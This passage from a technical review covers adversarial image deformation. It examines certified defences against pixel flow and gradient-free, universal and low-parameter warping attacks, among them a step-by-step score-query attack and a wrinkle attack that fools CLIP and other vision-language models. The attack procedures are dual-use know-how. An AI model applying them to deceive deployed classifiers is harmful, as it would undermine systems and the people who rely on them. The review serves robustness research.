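if they are uniform between −λ and λ. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared offsets in the flow field, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their sizes. With σ = 1.6 pixels and scores of 0.99 and 0.01, for example, the first bound is 1.6 × 2.33, or about 3.7 pixels.

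Nobody can compute the averages exactly, so Alfarra and colleagues use 100 random flows to pick the leading label and 100,000 more to find a value that $p_A$ very probably exceeds. For each certificate, there is a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample makes this value too high. *LipNeXt* (2026), which pursues deterministic certificates against noise, considers even this error rate unacceptable for security-critical uses and the number of forward passes prohibitive. Certifying flows on CIFAR-10 took Alfarra and colleagues about 9 seconds, apparently per image, with a ResNet-18, a far larger network than any that Ruoss and colleagues could certify.

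With σ = 0.1 in coordinates from −1 to 1, the smoothed classifiers were correct and certified at a radius of 2 pixels on 90.18% of MNIST images and 69.48% of CIFAR-10 images. At 5 pixels, the rates were 31.02% on MNIST and 46.90% on CIFAR-10. The paper's main text gives the 2-pixel CIFAR-10 figure as 60%.

### From a total budget to a limit per pixel

A radius of 5 pixels sounds far more generous than the half-pixel limits above, but it is a budget for the whole field. One pixel may move by 5 if all the others stay still. If every one of *D* offsets moves by ε, the field has an ℓ2 norm of ε√*D*, so a certificate of radius *r* covers the whole ℓ∞ limit only up to

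$$\varepsilon = \frac{r}{\sqrt{D}}$$

There are two offsets per pixel. For a radius of 2 pixels this gives:

| Image width | Offsets *D* | √*D* | Guaranteed ε (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (MNIST) | 1,568 | 39.6 | 0.051 |
| 32 (CIFAR-10) | 2,048 | 45.3 | 0.044 |
| 224 (ImageNet) | 100,352 | 316.8 | 0.006 |

The uniform version is worse, because moving every offset by ε gives an ℓ1 norm of ε*D*. On CIFAR-10, the same radius would then cover changes of only 0.001 pixels per offset. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that certificates for free flows cover only imperceptible deformations. Their example is a 2-pixel shift of the whole image, which on CIFAR-10 has a flow field with a norm of 64. Their formula would give 45, which is an error, but either figure is far beyond a radius of 2.

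Ordinary noise added to pixel values causes the same loss, a division by √*d*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions, according to the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023). Changing the noise distribution doesn't seem to help. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that when each dimension gets independent noise from the same distribution, no distribution scales much better with dimension than the normal one. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to any distribution. It shows that to protect every possible classifier against changes within an ℓ∞ limit, the noise's standard deviation must grow at least in proportion to √*d* times that limit for 99% of the pixels, so in a large enough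 image the noise hides the picture.

These theorems don't carry over directly to reading positions, because they must hold for every classifier, including one that reacts to each input number separately. A classifier that receives a warped image can't do that, since it can't detect displacement in a flat region, for instance. The results at larger σ suggest that this difference matters. With σ = 0.9, or 14.4 pixels on CIFAR-10, the random positions scatter across the whole image and beyond its borders. The MNIST classifier falls to roughly chance accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier is still correct and certified at a radius of 1 pixel on 50.69% of images, and its average certified radius is 14.61 pixels. Dividing that average by √*D* gives an ε of 0.32, in the same range as the limits that Ruoss and colleagues tested.

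This is a doubtful success. At that level of scrambling, shapes are gone and the classifier presumably relies on the remaining colours. Alfarra and colleagues also suggest that colour explains why some CIFAR-10 images have such large radii. A classifier that ignores pixel positions is easy to certify against flow, but it gets half the images wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the smoothed classifier has the original image, adds the attacker's flow to its own random flow, and resamples once. A real attacker would submit an already warped image, which the classifier would then warp again. Two successive warps generally don't equal one warp by the sum of the two flows, so the guarantee doesn't apply to such an attack. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker can alter only the deformation's parameters, which they consider realistic for attacks on simulators. Ruoss and colleagues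 make no such assumption, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable even at equal ε.

Smoothing works much better when the deformation has few parameters, because the noise then covers only a few dimensions. For rotations, Alfarra and colleagues randomise only the angle. They certify 91.82% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images for all rotations up to 10° either way. They also handle affine transformations, which have six parameters, and smooth ripples, which have eight.

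### Certificates since 2025

Recent work has mostly taken this approach of using fewer parameters, usually with deterministic proofs. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, certify robustness to rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. For a rotation, they compute each pixel's value at a few sample angles and fit one straight line below these values and another above. The value might cross a line between two samples, so they calculate a safety margin from its maximum rate of change and shift the lines outward by that margin. An existing verifier then carries the bounds through the network.

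The earlier method, DeepG, used a solver and repeated refinement for each pixel. Cohen and colleagues replaced both with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On MNIST, both methods certify 98% of images for rotations of up to 30° in either direction, but the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4. Some of the speedup is due to hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. A 30° rotation moves the corners of an MNIST image by almost 10 pixels, twenty times the largest limit in the table of flow certificates above.

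Cohen and colleagues can handle such large movements because they divide the 60° range into 60 intervals of one degree and prove each separately. With 6° intervals, their rate drops from 98% to 86%. Free flow can't practically be split this way, because halving the range of every offset on a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2^2048 cases. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of images for rotations up to 5°, using a network without special training.

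In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), Durand, Gariel and colleagues extend this kind of proof to camera movements in front of a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway. They bound each pixel by several straight lines instead of one, a technique from *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024). When the camera turns sideways by up to 5°, they certify 25% of MNIST images, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and no traffic signs. For a classifier that shows pilots whether a runway is visible, they certify 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

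Durand and colleagues read these low rates as evidence of vulnerability, though a missing certificate is weaker evidence than a successful attack. Their verifier is exact for the bounds it receives, but those bounds let each pixel take any value between its own lines, so they include images that no camera movement could produce. Also, 178 of the traffic-sign runs timed out.

Two papers address other restrictions. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) allows several transformations to act on several objects in one scene. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) replace a search over several parameters with one along a single space-filling curve, though in theory that search can stop at a local minimum and miss the worst case.

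None of these methods certifies flows that vary freely from pixel to pixel. Durand and colleagues list pixel flow among the changes that noise limits fail to describe. But for greyscale images, when the flow has no smoothness limit, a noise verifier needs only the per-pixel ranges from 2021. Durand and colleagues name α-β-CROWN as the dominant tool in recent verification competitions, and running it with those ranges would be an easy way to update the flow results. The certificates would also be valid for colour images, but the verifier would have to prove that the prediction holds even for colours that no flow can produce.

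## Deformation attacks with less access or fewer parameters

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker uses the classifier's gradients, computes a new flow field for each image, and offsets each pixel separately. Several studies have removed one or another of these advantages and found that deformation still fools many classifiers, though the amount of displacement required is often unclear.

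### Searching with scores alone

An attacker without gradients may still be able to submit images and read the score the classifier gives each label. Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, use these scores to search for a flow field. They blur the image, subtract the blurred version from the original to isolate the fine detail, warp only the detail, and add the blurred version back.

The attacker starts from a random guess μ for the whole flow field and improves it in rounds:

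1. Make ten random variations of the guess, $f_k = \mu + 0.2\,\epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ is a field of normally distributed random numbers.
2. Warp the detail with each variation, query the classifier, and compute the margin loss plus stAdv's smoothness penalty.
3. Subtract the average of the ten losses and divide by their standard deviation, which gives $\hat L_k$.
4. Move the guess towards the variations with low losses: $\mu \leftarrow \mu - 0.1 \times \frac{1}{10}\sum_k \hat L_k\,\epsilon_k$.
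5. Clip every offset to the current flow limit, and stop if the resulting image fools the classifier.

The sum in step 4 estimates a gradient and averages over the kinks at whole-pixel positions. But ten samples give only a rough estimate for thousands of offsets. If the loss were linear, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient would be about $1/\sqrt{1+D/n}$ for *n* samples and *D* offsets. This gives 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on a photograph 224 pixels wide, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

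The flow limit starts at 0.1 and rises in equal steps to a maximum. Because the attack stops at the first success, images that are easy to attack get small displacements. For example, if the maximum were 1 and the attack had 100 rounds, the limit would rise by 0.009 per round and reach about 0.2 after eleven rounds. Liu and colleagues don't give the maximum or a unit.

With at most 1,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of images against undefended classifiers. On VGG-19, it needed an average of 142 queries on CIFAR-10 and 205 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 median was 111, or about eleven rounds. By then, the linear estimate gives a cosine of only 0.23, so most of the movement in the flow field would still be random. Random displacement may therefore account for much of the success. Testing random fields of the same size would show how much the search adds.

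Against CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist noise, the success rates were:

| Defence | Best rival, 1,000 queries | STBA, 1,000 queries | Best rival, 10,000 queries | STBA, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 29.87% | 67.30% | 31.56% | 98.24% |
| MART | 24.10% | 61.53% | 25.12% | 93.27% |
| TRADES | 37.37% | 78.67% | 38.61% | 98.14% |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.26% | 80.12% | 43.33% | 96.83% |

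Three of the four attacks compared with STBA add noise of up to about 13 on the 0–255 scale, and the fourth changes a 3×3 patch. Those limits are fixed, while STBA's limit grows to an unknown maximum. The table therefore shows that training on noise doesn't protect against STBA, but it doesn't show that flow is more effective than noise at a comparable strength.

Liu and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that STBA does better than its rivals on every target. At 1,000 queries, ASH, a noise attack, did better than STBA on two defended classifiers for STL-10, a collection of photographs 96 pixels wide, and on one for ImageNet. The STL-10 comparison is also unreliable, because fourteen of the sixteen results for rival attacks on undefended classifiers at 1,000 queries are identical to those for ImageNet, almost certainly because of a copying error.

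In their most informative experiment, they warp the blurred part of the image instead of the detail. The attack's success rate against VGG-19 fell from 99.4% to 31.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 27.7% on ImageNet. This drop is expected because the attack depends on local contrast, and blurring reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels.

However, moving only the detail can produce pixel values that ordinary bilinear resampling cannot. Suppose a black area meets an area of value 200, and the blur gives half its weight to the pixel itself and a quarter to each horizontal neighbour. The last black pixel then has a blurred value of 50 and a detail value of −50. If the black pixel beside it, whose blurred value is 0, is given that detail value, its new value is −50. STBA's images can therefore lie outside the flow threat model even when every offset is within the limit.

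STBA's images fooled some classifiers that the attacker had never queried. The highest transfer rate between two networks was 74.7% on CIFAR-10 and 73.2% on ImageNet. Images made against defended networks tended to transfer better. In March 2024, Liu and colleagues submitted one image to three commercial recognition services and the top labels changed, but one image isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Some of STBA's images have jagged distortions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding a fine-grained flow from estimated gradients.

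In *Amora*, Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019) attack face recognition without searching over every pixel. They used an image generator to make 182 faces smile by small degrees, measured how the pixels moved, and collected roughly 10,000 flow fields that had misled each of two recognition systems or made it unsure. From these they learned pairs of components, one for the face and one for the flow. To attack a new face, they find the mixture of face components that reproduces it, then combine the matching flow components in the same proportions.

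With the largest offset scaled to 6, presumably in pixels, the attack succeeded on 55% of images against a system built on VGG16 and 23% against one built on ResNet-50. At 0.1, the rates were 34% and 1%. Such a small flow should have little effect, so the VGG16 system probably misidentified about a third of the faces even without the attack.

It is also unclear how much the learned patterns help. Among images with an SSIM of at least 0.95, learned fields succeeded against the VGG16 system 37.3% of the time and random ones at most 4.6%. Among the most similar images by a cosine measure, learned fields succeeded 42.0% of the time and random ones up to 44.4%. Whether learned fields are better when the change is subtle, as Wang and colleagues argue, depends on how subtlety is measured.

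### One field for every image

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, train a network to produce a single flow field and a single noise pattern that work on as many images as possible. The attacker needs gradients during training but can then alter any new image without further computation. The training loss takes a logarithm of each image's cross-entropy, so getting another image misclassified improves the loss more than worsening a prediction that is already wrong.

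Their limit applies to the differences between neighbouring flow vectors:

$$\max_j \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_p \Big[(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_{q_j})^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_{q_j})^2\Big]} \le 0.1$$

Here *n* is the number of pixels and $q_j$ is the neighbour of pixel *p* in direction *j* (up, down, left or right). Zhang and colleagues infer that no two neighbours differ by more than 0.1, and treat this as a limit on how far a pixel can move. Neither conclusion follows, because the formula averages over the image. On CIFAR-10, one pixel could move 2.26 pixels while every other pixel stayed still.

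Like stAdv's penalty, the formula allows any shift of the whole image. The network produces offsets between 0 and 1, and the program then scales them to meet the limit. If the offsets average 0.5 and the formula gives 0.01, the program multiplies them by ten, so the image shifts by an average of 5 pixels both horizontally and vertically.

The table shows the share of test images that each attack fooled, with noise limits converted to the 0–255 scale:

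| Target | Noise 10.2 | Noise 7.65 and flow | Noise 10.2 and flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 84.25% | 86.86% | 89.59% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 88.58% | 89.45% | 89.56% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 89.23% | 90.09% | 90.09% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 97.06% | 98.25% | 98.47% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 94.80% | 97.00% | 99.24% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 95.15% | 96.74% | 99.03% |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 90.60% | 94.42% | 97.82% |

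On all seven networks, flow combined with a quarter less noise changed more labels than the full noise alone. At equal noise, adding flow raised the share of labels changed by about 1 to 7 percentage points. The gains on CIFAR-10 may be small because the attack was already near a ceiling. An attack that made a network assign every image to the same class would change about 90% of the labels, since a tenth of the images already belong to that class.

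Noise alone accounts for most of the success in the table. Zhang and colleagues report results for flow alone in heat maps but not in their tables. Flow may also have helped when training images were scarce. With 500 images, flow combined with weaker noise still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 60% of the ImageNet validation set.

The effect of flow on a single image suggests why a fixed field is at a disadvantage. For a small flow, the loss on image *x* changes by the sum of $h_i(x) \cdot f_i$, where $h_i$ again combines local contrast with sensitivity. An attacker who must use one field for *N* images can exploit only the average of $h_i$:

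$$\varepsilon \sum_i \Big\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_x h_i(x) \Big\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \varepsilon \sum_i \|h_i(x)\|_1$$

The right-hand side is the average gain when every image gets its own field. The two sides are equal only if, at each pixel, the same direction of movement helps on every image.

Suppose a classifier would fail if a certain pixel were brighter. Brightness at that pixel rises by 100 per pixel to the right in one photograph, falls by 100 in another, and is constant in a third. Moving the sampling position 0.1 pixels to the right changes the pixel by +10, −10 and 0, while universal noise of +8 would brighten it in all three. A universal noise attacker needs the classifier to react similarly across images, but a universal flow attacker also needs the images to have edges with similar positions and directions.

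Larger flows can partly avoid this problem. A rippled field makes edges jagged wherever they are, and half-pixel offsets blur fine detail in any image. A classifier that reacts to jaggedness or blur could therefore fail on many images even if their edges are in different places. The small-flow formula doesn't capture these effects.

Like Xiao and colleagues, they see the changes concentrate along edges and conclude that edges matter to neural networks. This inference is even weaker here because the flow field is the same for every image.

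*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) also shows that training against universal attacks makes a classifier more robust to them. Such training does not necessarily protect against a field designed for one image.

### Wrinkles that warp and shade

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, reduce the attack to a few numbers that describe wrinkles, like those in a creased poster. They target vision-language models, which relate images to text. Their program places ripples of three sizes at random centres and adds them up to get a height *z* at each point. Each reading position then moves in proportion to the slope of the surface:

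$$\Delta u = \gamma_u \frac{\partial z}{\partial u}, \qquad \Delta v = \gamma_v \frac{\partial z}{\partial v}$$

After this warp, the program multiplies the brightness of each pixel by

$$b + \beta\,\hat z$$

where ẑ is the height rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A genetic algorithm searches for good settings using the model's output instead of gradients. It keeps the best of eight candidates, combines and mutates them, and repeats this for up to 350 evaluations per image. Until a candidate fools the model, its score rewards both a lower probability for the correct label and similarity to the original. After that, only similarity counts.

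Hu and colleagues tested 300 photographs, ten from each of 30 categories, on four versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to text labels. They compared the strongest version of the wrinkle attack with ITA, which changes only the lighting. The figures are percentages classified correctly:

| Model | Unaltered | Lighting only (ITA) | Wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 46 | 43 |
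| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 64 | 58 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 84 | 66 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 51 | 42 |

They then gave the altered images to other models that write captions and answer questions. Correct answers fell from 68% to 45% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 45% to 14% for OpenFlamingo. Across six such models, accuracy was only 3 to 6 points lower than with ITA. The gap was wider in one captioning result, where OpenFlamingo scored 30.18 under wrinkles and 53.93 under ITA. The models have 3 to 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

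Hu and colleagues call the brightness change mild, but their settings allow *b* to range from 0.4 to 0.8 and β from 0.2 to 0.4. At the midpoints of those ranges, the multiplier varies from 0.6 to 0.9, which lowers a pixel value of 200 to between 120 and 180. An additive attacker with δ = 8 could lower it only to 192. The darkening also affects flat areas, where displacement alone would change almost nothing.

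The lighting-only results show that changes in brightness alone can cause large losses. But subtracting ITA's effect from that of the wrinkles doesn't isolate the effect of displacement, because the two attacks change the lighting in different ways. Hu and colleagues test each size of ripple separately and find that small ripples usually work best alone. This test doesn't isolate displacement either, because every ripple affects both the reading positions and the shading.

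Their formulas allow the effects of the warp and the shading to be tested separately. Halving the height of every ripple halves the displacement but leaves the shading unchanged, because ẑ still runs from 0 to 1. A researcher could flatten the ripples gradually and measure how much of the attack's success remains. Setting the brightness multiplier to 1 everywhere would test the warp alone.

The size of the warp is also hard to determine. A large ripple with the lowest permitted height (0.4) and a frequency of 1 has a slope of about 1.26 near its centre. With the lowest value of γ (0.4), this gives an offset of 0.5. If coordinates run from 0 to 1, that is half the width of the image. If the program instead measures slopes per pixel and offsets in pixels, the offset is about 0.002 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. The actual offset is presumably between these two values.

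### Nine control points against radar images

*SRAW-Attack* tests warping without a change in shading. It targets networks that identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which a moving radar builds up from its echoes. The attacker has gradients but controls only nine points, one at the centre of each cell in a 3×3 grid. Each point has two offsets, so the attacker sets 18 numbers, compared with 2,048 for free flow on a CIFAR-10 image.

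A thin-plate spline turns those 18 numbers into a smooth flow field. For the horizontal reading position it has the form

$$g(u,v) = a_1 + a_u u + a_v v + \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\, r_i^2 \ln r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from (u, v) to control point *i*. The first three terms describe a uniform shift or stretch, and the sum bends the picture around the control points. Solving a system of linear equations gives the coefficients that carry each point to its chosen position. The vertical position has its own formula of the same kind.

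The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the control points, averaging it over several warped versions of the image to reduce noise. After each step, it projects the points back within their limits. The central point, which covers the vehicle, has a tighter limit than the eight background points, because radar classifiers often rely heavily on the background.

On MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicle types, the attack fooled eight networks on 70.59% to 85.94% of the images they had classified correctly. The average was 78.62%, compared with 72.95% for PGD noise and 74.11% for the best competing attack. The PGD figure is surprisingly low for white-box attacks on undefended networks, and the paper doesn't give the noise limit, so the small lead over noise can't show that warping is the stronger method.

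On a ResNet, defences weakened noise attacks more than warping attacks. Adversarial training with PGD reduced the success rate of noise from 79.13% to 48.33% and that of warping from 81.73% to 62.95%. JPEG compression reduced the success rate of noise to 46.24% but left that of warping at 78.60%. The 2018 experiments with blurring showed the same pattern.

Radar images probably suit this attack because their backgrounds are grainy, so even a smooth movement can change many pixel values. The altered images scored better on SSIM and LPIPS than those from rival attacks, but an SSIM of 0.57 is still far from 1. The researchers also acknowledge that it's unclear how anyone would carry out the attack on a working radar.

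If a flow is a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, the attacker can exploit only the part of the gradient that those patterns can express, as with Elastic's blur. But having few parameters helps an attacker who has to estimate gradients, because the estimates are much more accurate. By the linear calculation above, an estimate from ten random samples has a cosine of about 0.6 with the true gradient when there are 18 parameters, compared with 0.07 for free flow on CIFAR-10.

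Deformations with fewer parameters can also produce attacks that transfer better. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* uses deformation to find noise that also works on other classifiers. Its eight-parameter perspective change gave an average success rate of 80.7%, while smoothed pixel-by-pixel displacement stayed below 70% at every strength tested.

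*AutoFFS* (2026) deforms images to help plan facial feminization surgery rather than to attack a classifier. It moves control points in a patient's scan until several classifiers assign a chosen label, and penalises sharp bending to keep the result physically plausible.

### Budgets that do not match

These methods limit different quantities:

| Attack | What its limit applies to | Largest displacement of a pixel |
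|---|---|---|
| STBA | Each offset | Starts at 0.1, final value not given |
| Amora | Size of the whole field | Up to 6 in tests, presumably pixels |
| Universal flow | Average difference between neighbours | No limit |
| Wrinkles | Ranges for the wrinkle settings | No stated limit |
| SRAW | Movement of control points | No stated limit |

Pixels can move farther than the limit on control points. If the left column of SRAW's grid moves left by *r*, the right column moves right by *r*, and the middle column stays still, the spline stretches the image uniformly in the horizontal direction. The outer columns are only two-thirds of the way from the centre to the edge, so pixels at the edge move by 1.5*r*.

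The units of the offsets also cause confusion. *Potential Auto-driving Threat* (2022), which applies a universal flow field to networks that remove rain from photographs, multiplies each offset by the image's height or width minus one, so an offset of 0.1 is about 22 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe 0.1 as a tenth of a pixel.

For these reasons, STBA's 98% success rate against a defended classifier can't be ranked against that of a 0.3-pixel or 1.6-pixel flow. Amora comes closest to allowing a comparison because it reports success at each size of flow, but it attacks face recognition systems rather than CIFAR-10 classifiers. For the other methods, recording the largest horizontal and vertical offsets in pixels for each successful image would show which images stayed within a given ε. STBA would also need to apply its flow to the whole image, and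 the wrinkle attack would need to omit its shading.
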